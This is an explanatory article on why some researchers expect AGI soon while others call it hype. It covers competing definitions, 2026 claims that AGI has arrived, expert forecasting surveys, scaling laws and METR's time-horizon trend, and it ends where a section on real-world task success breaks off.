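# Why some AI researchers expect AGI soon and others see hype

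## What AGI, timelines and hype mean in this dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive tasks, from proving theorems to planning a house move. Narrow AI, by contrast, handles only specific tasks, such as playing chess. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few other companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier labs, have the stated goal of building AGI, and many of their staff expect to reach it within a few years. Many academics, critics and historians call that expectation hype.

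Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate and a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Donald Trump announced Stargate, an infrastructure investment, with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank in January 2025. The US House of Representatives passed the moratorium the same year.

### Definitions of AGI

The term AGI predates the current AI boom. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* credits the researcher Ben Goertzel with introducing it around 2007. But a briefing titled *AGI* from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, includes a 1997 definition that concerned industrial and military operations. No organization has the authority to set the term's meaning.

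The broadest definition in common use compares AI with people across the whole range of mental work. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for research on neural networks, sets the threshold at "nearly all of the cognitive things that humans do". His definition doesn't specify which humans. Language models can already reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which almost nobody can, but as Todd points out, employers hire specialists, not people picked at random. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind specified skilled adults. In their scheme, a system that matches the median skilled adult over a wide range of non-physical tasks is "competent" AGI, and one that reaches the 90th percentile is "expert" AGI.

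OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI in terms of paid work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* separates two requirements in that definition. The system has to be capable across many kinds of work, and it has to do the work without a person directing every step. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, saw the difference when he asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. According to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, the model finished the job, but Halperin had to sit with it for three hours. The charter also leaves "most" undefined. People could reach different verdicts on the same system depending on whether they count occupations or add up wages, and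 on whether they include work such as plumbing and nursing.

Forecasters need a stricter wording because they must be able to tell afterwards whether the event happened. The strictest recent example is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on the institute's recurring Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). To qualify in the spring 2026 survey, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

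Suppose a company built a system that outperformed the best lawyers, accountants, programmers and everyone else who works at a desk, but charged ten times their fees. It would easily meet Hinton's definition but fail LEAP's, only because of its price. A cheaper system that outperformed ordinary workers in most jobs but performed very badly in a few might meet the charter's definition and would also fail LEAP's.

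A fourth approach borrows from the psychology of human intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, describes a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that takes a well-educated adult as the standard and splits general intelligence into ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Unlike the other definitions, this one makes progress visible. Todd doubts that even a score of 100% would amount to AGI, because some human abilities are hard to capture in any benchmark.

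### Claims in 2026 that AGI has arrived

The term is loose enough that some people now say AGI has already arrived. In February 2026, four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in a *Nature* comment that current language models qualify. They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the data scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on AI ethics and policy. According to Johnson, writing for the university, they reason that a fair test cannot require a machine to know everything or master every task, because no person does. They look instead for the kind of evidence people accept of one another's intelligence: literacy and adequate conversation at the lowest level, then olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. They hold that frontier models pass both levels. Revolutionary discoveries would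 be stronger evidence, but the group does not require them because few humans make any. It also does not require a body, speed or profitability, and it regards the last two as possible results of general intelligence rather than part of it.

In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, the linguist Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Rodger (2026) object to comparing AI with human intelligence at all. They argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so we learn little from an AI matching one isolated person.

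Industry leaders made the claim more loosely. In March, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved. His test was whether an AI could create a $1 billion company. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, noted that AGI has no accepted definition. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Huang again said that AGI had been achieved.

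OpenAI's launch materials, however, made no such formal claim. When reporters asked Brockman whether the company was announcing AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The term once had legal force in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Hanna and Bender cite a leaked agreement in which the two companies defined AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit. Days before the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly dismissed AGI as at best an irrelevant marketing term.

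Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Marcus applied a ten-point list he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. The list includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. Marcus judged that Astra met one or two of the points.

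Astra's test results are consistent with both views. The model meets the San Diego group's criteria, because weaker models already did. It also did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests systems on unfamiliar games without instructions, scoring 99.9% when it could carry its reasoning over from one move to the next and 62.7% under the standard set-up, which removes that memory. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the benchmark's organisers said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed puzzles lack the open-endedness of the real world. On more ordinary work, Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. Neither score compares it directly with professionals, but it is hard to see how a system with those scores could beat the top tenth of every desk-based occupation at 90% of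 their tasks, as LEAP's definition requires.

People who agree that AGI is here may mean nearly opposite things by it. Forrester, a technology consultancy, says in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that AGI has reached a first, "competent" stage, which it defines as effective work within a specific domain under close supervision. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems".

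### Timelines

In this debate, a timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive. Newspapers tend to report it as a year, while forecasters prefer to give a probability for each year, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, Todd gives about a 25% chance that AI able to automate AI research and development will exist before 2029. A headline writer could report that Todd expects such AI soon, although this estimate implies about a 75% chance that it won't exist before that date.

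A prediction of "AGI by 2029" is wrong if 2029 ends without AGI, but neither outcome would prove wrong a forecast that gives AGI a 25% chance by then. It takes many forecasts to show whether things a person rates at 25% happen about a quarter of the time, and AGI will arrive at most once.

A single forecast year leaves out much of what LEAP's results show. The median expert gave an 80% probability that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, assuming it did, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the later figures by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the 50% point in the late 2050s. These results are approximate because each forecast is a median of many people's answers. The institute asked when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, so the dates include any time experts need to be convinced.

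People may also be giving dates for different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide use and from measurable effects on society. Productivity gains from electricity appeared across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. But better definitions would not end the dispute, because Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

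### Three charges inside the word "hype"

Hype means promises about a technology that go beyond the evidence and attract money, attention or talent. Critics who call an AGI forecast hype may be claiming that it is false, that the forecaster does not believe it, or that the forecaster believes it for bad reasons. Critics made at least two of these claims about Huang's September declaration within days.

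Halperin called the claim false, telling Roytburg that the models are astounding but are not AGI. Given a definition of AGI, tests of the system can settle that question, regardless of Huang's motives. The evidence about a forecast for 2030 is less direct, and the forecast can't be settled yet.

TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* accused Huang of insincerity, remarking that he sounded as if he were just trying to sell more Nvidia chips. The charge has some support, since Huang had called the AGI milestone senseless on an earnings call in August. A financial interest alone is much weaker evidence, because people often sincerely believe what benefits them financially. Better evidence would be a gap between what someone says in public and what they say in private, or do with their own money and career.

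Hanna and Bender mostly argue that people believe in AGI for bad reasons. They describe AGI as a vague idea that draws on the mystique of fringe ideologies, and mention that Ilya Sutskever used to lead office chants of "Feel the AGI!" when he was OpenAI's chief scientist. The chanting does not suggest that he secretly disbelieved. A critic can accuse some executives of promoting AGI without believing in it and some engineers of believing in it too easily, but can hardly accuse one person of both.

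Inferring that a belief is false because someone holds it for bad reasons is the genetic fallacy. An engineer who picked up a belief from colleagues may still be right. But the origin of a belief can affect its value as testimony. If an engineer would expect AGI soon whatever the models did, outsiders can't learn anything about the models from the engineer's confidence.

### The groups and the symmetry principle

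Frontier lab staff see new models before the public does, and many have a financial stake in the models' success. AI safety researchers, some of whom work inside the labs, study how advanced AI could cause catastrophe. Many of them expect AGI soon and fear it. Academic AI researchers know the technology but usually lack the labs' computing budgets, and they disagree widely among themselves. Critics in linguistics and ethics, such as the linguist Bender and the sociologist Hanna, doubt that the term AGI has a definite meaning. Scholars of science and religion study how communities come to share convictions, so their evidence is more about the people who believe in AGI than about the technology.

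Working in industry or academia does not determine a person's opinion. Brundage worked at OpenAI and helped write the list Marcus used to judge that Astra fell short, while the four San Diego academics, one of them a linguist, think AGI is already here.

To explain why such people believe what they do, it helps to have a rule against explaining only the beliefs one disagrees with. David Bloor, a sociologist of science at the University of Edinburgh, proposed one in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). Scholars had tended to explain false beliefs by interests, upbringing or social pressure, and to treat true beliefs as needing no explanation beyond the evidence. Bloor's symmetry principle holds that the same kinds of cause should explain true and false beliefs.

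The rule suits AGI forecasts particularly well because nobody yet knows which of them are true. Anyone who attributes the engineer's optimism to salary and the professor's doubt to good judgement has assumed that the professor is right. If share options can bias the engineer, the professor can be biased by a reputation built on methods that larger models have overtaken, or by an audience that buys books against AI. And if the professor gets credit for weighing evidence, so should the engineer who has watched successive models improve.

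The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that a belief someone reaches by weighing evidence has a different kind of cause from one absorbed from friends, and that symmetry blurs the distinction. The objection is strong, but it concerns how people reason, which doesn't settle whether they are right. There is still reason to ask both the engineer and the professor what they have seen and what they would lose by changing their minds.

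## What surveys show about who expects AGI and when

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build computers with the intelligence of an adult human. A quarter expected it to take more than 50 years, and 17% chose 20 years. Pollsters have since put similar questions to thousands of AI researchers. The answers differ by decades depending on who replied and how the question was worded, so a date from a survey is hard to interpret without knowing both.

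### Conference audiences and the first expert survey

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe Michie's poll and several others. In 2006 many prominent AI researchers, including the surviving participants of the field's founding workshop, met at Dartmouth College. Of the 123 people who voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% said never and another 41% in more than 50 years. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on AGI gave even odds that a machine would pass for human in conversation (the Turing test) by 2040, and even odds that one would do Nobel-level research by 2045. The technology had changed little between the two meetings, but people who go to a conference on AGI usually think it is worth pursuing.

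In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups to take a survey, and 170 (31%) answered. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and asked by what year it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median answers were 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

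The 2040 figure depends heavily on who replied. Among people who had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford, 65% answered, compared with 29% of the hundred most cited AI authors and 10% of a Greek association of AI researchers. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 answers, and its median was 2040. The median was 2050 for both the most cited authors and the Greek researchers, and 2048 for the fourth group, from a conference on the philosophy of AI where many doubted large claims. Müller and Bostrom also excluded anyone who answered "never" from these figures (4% of respondents for a 50% chance and 16.5% for a 90% chance), which makes the dates slightly earlier than if everyone had been counted.

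### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, tries to survey the whole field by writing to everyone it can find who has recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, when the response rate was 15%. In December 2024 the project wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It published those results only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), so the newest answers in the longest-running series are two years old.

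AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* uses a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's: high-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and to think about what is feasible, not what companies will adopt.

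In 2016, surveyed researchers gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. In 2022 the date was 2059, and in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, it was 2047. Part of that last shift could have come from a change in the sample, because AI Impacts had expanded from two publication venues to six. But it used the same six in 2024, when the date was another five years earlier, at 2042. Between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

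These dates are the group's combined forecast, and its members disagree widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 2023 group also gave a 10% chance of such machines by 2027.

### Why the same researchers gave 2047 and 2116

AI Impacts also asks when every occupation will be fully automatable. The answers are far later.

| Round | Researchers | Even odds that machines do every task better and more cheaply | Even odds that every occupation is automatable |
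|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Taken literally, the answers contradict each other. Jobs are made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job. The date in the last column should therefore be no later than the date beside it, but it was 69 years later in 2023 and 56 years later in 2024.

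No respondent has to have contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts randomly assigns the question about tasks and the question about occupations to different people. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the difference in wording must account for most of the gap between their answers.

The survey team does not know exactly why the wording matters so much. One plausible reason is that one question makes people think in more detail. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls the event with the later forecast "full automation of labor", and respondents reach that question after giving dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher. Having just thought about specific jobs, they may find full automation harder to imagine than people asked about "every task" in the abstract. If so, the later date may reflect more careful thought. It could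 equally be too late, because people who picture a job as it exists today may underestimate how easily employers could reorganise it around machines.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) merged the two sets of answers from 2023 into one forecast, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range represents the researchers' opinion better than either 2047 or 2116 alone. The direction of change is more certain than the dates, because researchers came to expect AI sooner under both wordings. Between 2022 and 2024, the date for tasks moved 17 years earlier and the date for occupations 66 years earlier.

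Wording can distort answers about small probabilities even more. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel, asked people to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when it asked for a percentage, but about one in 15 million when it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of the odds of other events. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) uses this result to argue that the wording of LEAP's questions is suspect too.

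### Who declines to answer

When 85% or 90% of the people invited to a survey do not reply, its accuracy depends on whether non-respondents hold similar views to respondents. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

Grace defends the survey's method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so few recipients could have known it would ask about human-level machines or extinction. The project paid respondents about $50 each, which gives people without strong opinions a reason to take part. It also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied. Women were about a third less likely than average to answer, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes. People with first degrees from Asia were also less likely to answer, and those who did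 expected human-level machines earlier than others. A perfectly representative sample might therefore have given an earlier date.

Those checks cannot account for people who refuse to take part because they think the questions are foolish. Grace knows of a few, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might be a tenth of non-respondents, though she doubts the share is that high. Even if it were, they would be only about one in twelve of everyone invited, and the median would have moved only slightly later if they had all answered "centuries away".

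### The London survey and its objection to predictions

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London argue that pollsters should not ask researchers for such dates at all. They say that forecasting questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that probabilities and dates hide the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science. They add that the organisation behind the AI Impacts surveys focuses on existential risk, meaning the danger of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.

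Their own survey ran in June and July 2024. They invited 99,516 AI preprint authors and analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who began the questionnaire. The analysed responses amount to about 4% of those invited, well below AI Impacts' 15% in 2023.

Just over half (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, while 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The team deliberately left AGI undefined and did not ask for a date. A researcher who expects AGI in 2030 and one who expects it in 2300 could both agree that it is inevitable, so the result is consistent with either of AI Impacts' dates.

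The London team also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. In the AI Impacts survey a few months later, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. These findings are compatible because a person can give an extreme event a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud or misinformation. In the London survey, worries varied with beliefs about AGI. Hype was the main worry for 10% of those who did not think AGI was inevitable, compared with 2% of those who did. Existential risk and the control of AI were the main worry for 5% of those who thought AGI was inevitable and 1% of those who did not.

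Grace replies that governments already act on guesses about AI whenever they decide to rush or regulate it, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge. She also says the forecasts are rough and that nobody should rely on the exact numbers. Sarma and colleagues take a similar view, noting that experts necessarily have no track record on AGI itself, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. But the London team did not fully avoid prediction either, because calling something inevitable predicts it without giving a date that could prove the prediction wrong.

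### Whether current methods are enough

People can expect AGI eventually and still doubt that today's methods will produce it. In a 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Scaling means improving models by using more computing power, data and training, and it is central to the frontier labs' strategy. The result doesn't show when respondents think another method might succeed.

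*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compares the views of academics, people in industry and AI safety researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 answered. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Respondents rated the statement "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and 27% agreed. The average rating was 2.40 among academics, 2.29 in industry and 3.57 among safety researchers.

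The industry average was slightly lower than the academic one, the opposite of what we would expect if working in industry made people believe in AGI. But the groups are tiny. Field's averages match what 14 people in industry and 7 safety researchers would produce, and if just two of the 14 had each chosen an answer one point higher, the industry average would have been above the academic one. Industry and academia are best treated as indistinguishable here.

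The safety researchers' higher score is less fragile, because the seven would have had to lower their answers by more than a point on average to match the academics. But most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, with which Field was also affiliated. They may share teachers, reading and friends, and people who apply for a safety fellowship may already think that powerful AI is coming. The seven also strongly rejected the claim that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", giving it an average score of 1.86, compared with 3.18 for academics and 2.93 for industry.

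The London survey, which had a far larger sample, also gives no sign that industry work in general makes people credulous. Hype was the main worry for 7% of researchers in firms and 4% of those at universities. Researchers in firms were also more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. Many companies that employ AI researchers do not build frontier models, so neither survey can establish what people at OpenAI or Anthropic believe.

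### Surveys from 2026

LEAP's spring 2026 round, held from 20 April to 11 May, also included superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. Both they and the experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The superforecasters' slightly earlier date is notable because they have no special knowledge of AI and usually no stake in it.

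The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered in summer 2025 now expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040, and the superforecasters' expectations had risen more than the experts'.

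The institute often asks LEAP panellists to predict the panel's own later judgement, so the results need careful reading. In one question about 2030, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say that AI had followed a "rapid" progress scenario. The institute at first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress. The two can differ a lot, because a panellist who is certain that progress will be slow may still expect a minority of colleagues to judge otherwise. The institute corrected its report after critics objected, according to an update quoted in *Introducing LEAP*. This problem affects the AGI question less, because panellists estimate the chance that a majority will agree that AGI exists.

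Other studies have found superforecasters more cautious. *How fast is AI going to develop?* (Klement, 2026) summarises research by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who presented three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 to 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The AI specialists and the public gave somewhat more weight to rapid progress, while the superforecasters leaned towards slower development. Members of each group disagreed widely.

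People who volunteer to forecast AI can expect AGI much sooner than published researchers do. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from AI Futures Project, reports that participants in a forecasting exercise on AI in 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, a broad sample of published researchers gave 2042 for a similar but not identical milestone. The volunteers may know more about recent progress, or they may have volunteered because they already expected AGI soon. Even in the second case, their forecast isn't necessarily less accurate. Todd (2026) argues in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most groups' forecasts for the past 18 months were too slow.

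In the most recent survey, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, a month after OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible. Cybernews used a much less demanding definition of AGI than LEAP did, counting a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for. A sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if it were random.

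In the same poll, 52.4% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. Since two thirds thought AGI was already here or within five years away, at least 19 of the 103 respondents must have held both opinions, and they presumably expect the breakthrough soon. The AAAI result is therefore weaker evidence of long timelines than it may seem, because a researcher can reject scaling as a path to AGI and still expect AGI by 2031.

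### The missing survey of frontier lab staff

The beliefs of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind matter most to this dispute, but no published poll appears to have asked a representative sample of them when they expect AGI. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 survey probably under-represents them, because the frontier companies now publish less at the conferences it recruits from. LEAP's panel includes technical staff from such companies, but the institute's account of the spring results gives a single median for all experts. Karger's team grouped its 27 industry specialists with the policy experts.

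The closest thing to data on these employees is a set of filmed interviews that Palisade Research, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, published in 2026 with twelve current and former staff of the three companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts, that safety teams are over-represented and that Palisade does not consider the group representative. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, but these estimates don't show when either researcher expects AGI.

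The belief that lab staff expect AGI within a few years therefore rests mainly on public statements by executives and outspoken employees. LEAP offers some indirect support, since its median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading labs do. But executives have investors to persuade, and employees who agree to be filmed may hold stronger opinions than those who decline. In the Palisade interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her.

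## The case made by researchers who expect AGI soon

Executives and staff at the frontier labs expect AGI soon for reasons that outsiders can examine. They argue that bigger training runs have improved models predictably for years, and that the length of the tasks models can complete is growing exponentially. Models now also help build their successors, which should speed up progress further. Some skeptics have changed their minds after using the newest systems every day. If these trends continue, the argument goes, AGI will arrive within a few years.

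### Scaling laws and the "bitter lesson"

Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce its loss, which is its error in predicting the next piece of a text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of many sizes and found that loss falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows. They estimated that loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training. Ten times the computing power therefore reduces the loss by about 11%.

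Each further 11% reduction in loss costs ten times as much as the last. But loss falls along a regular curve, so a company can train small models and estimate a much larger one's loss before paying for it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that labs had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Their Chinchilla model beat one four times its size, and loss remained predictable after this correction.

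The historical argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). He observed that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first, until simpler methods that made better use of growing computing power did better. The computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Sutton found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Many people at the labs conclude from this that they do not need a theory of intelligence before building it.

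Sutton doubts that language models are the right application of the lesson. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they learn to imitate what people write, but should learn from the consequences of their own actions. Labs now address part of this objection by also training models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Sutton also wants systems that keep learning after release, which this training does not provide.

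A model's loss is also much easier to forecast than its abilities. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes a member of OpenAI's team as saying that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". This link has held up well in past models, but no known theory guarantees it for the next one.

Leading models' score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, rose from about 10% to 25% during 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, say that such gains came largely without larger training runs, and infer that developers still have other clever techniques to find. A critic could cite these gains as evidence that scaling alone is no longer enough, as most respondents to the AAAI survey thought.

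Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* notes that in November 2026 OpenAI published its record of how well successive base models predict unseen text. OpenAI tests them on its own private code, which the models cannot have memorised from the internet. METR calculated from this record that loss, a measure of prediction error, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Researchers who expect AGI soon can fairly say that progress in training base models has not run out, although it is now well ahead of the 2020 scaling curve rather than following it.

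### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known evidence for rapid progress is a chart by METR, which investors and researchers study "with Talmudic intensity", according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* The chart plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. It then runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the model's time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

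The length of the tasks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. A logistic curve fitted to those two points, using the logarithm of task length, predicts that the model would succeed on roughly 71% of one-hour tasks and 28% of 24-hour ones. Task length here means the time a person needs, and the model often takes far less.

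Frontier models had a 50% horizon of about one hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models reached up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The two endpoints alone would imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, but they are not strictly comparable because METR changed its tasks. The doubling time was longer over 2019 to 2025, at 196 days (about 6.4 months) according to METR's January 2026 update.

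These numbers alarm people because, if the trend continues, AI could do month-long tasks around September 2027 and year-long tasks around October 2028. A full-time worker puts in about 167 hours a month and 2,000 hours a year. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings, and going from 27 to 2,000 takes 6.2, at 3.6 months each. At the older pace of one doubling every 196 days, the dates would be April 2028 and March 2030.

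This calculation assumes that:

- the doubling time stays constant;
- METR's figure of 27 hours is accurate, although measurements are least certain for the longest tasks (for Opus 4.5 the upper limit of METR's estimate was over 20 hours);
- a year-long project is harder than a day-long one in the same way that a day-long task is harder than a one-hour task;
- succeeding half the time is good enough to be useful.

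Critics have attacked every one of these.

### Whether the trend will last and what it measures

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the recent speed-up may be a one-time effect. Labs had been rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, until it approached the amount they use for basic training. Once it caught up, growth in time horizons could return to its older rate, leaving the trend less than a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Horizons were still doubling quickly in November 2026, but the argument did not depend on a slowdown by then.

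Another worry is that models reach longer horizons only because companies pay for more and more computation on each task. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against this. One reader who commented on it suggested checking whether the cost of the tasks is doubling faster than the horizon.

A longer-running dispute concerns what the tasks represent. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Witkin says that METR's human testers were few and drawn largely from its staff's circle, and that many of the tasks are unrealistic. METR itself listed several ways the tasks differ from real work. A computer can score every task automatically, so few call for value judgements. Models do not have to coordinate or compete with other agents, they rarely have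 to ration a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences.

METR has found evidence of the same gap. According to an entry in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests. Everyday office work is still harder to get right consistently. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* covers a benchmark of personal tasks involving emails, calendars and spreadsheets. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it completed fewer than half of the tasks on all three attempts.

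The most direct challenge comes from the labs' own data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations of METR's results predict task lengths 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

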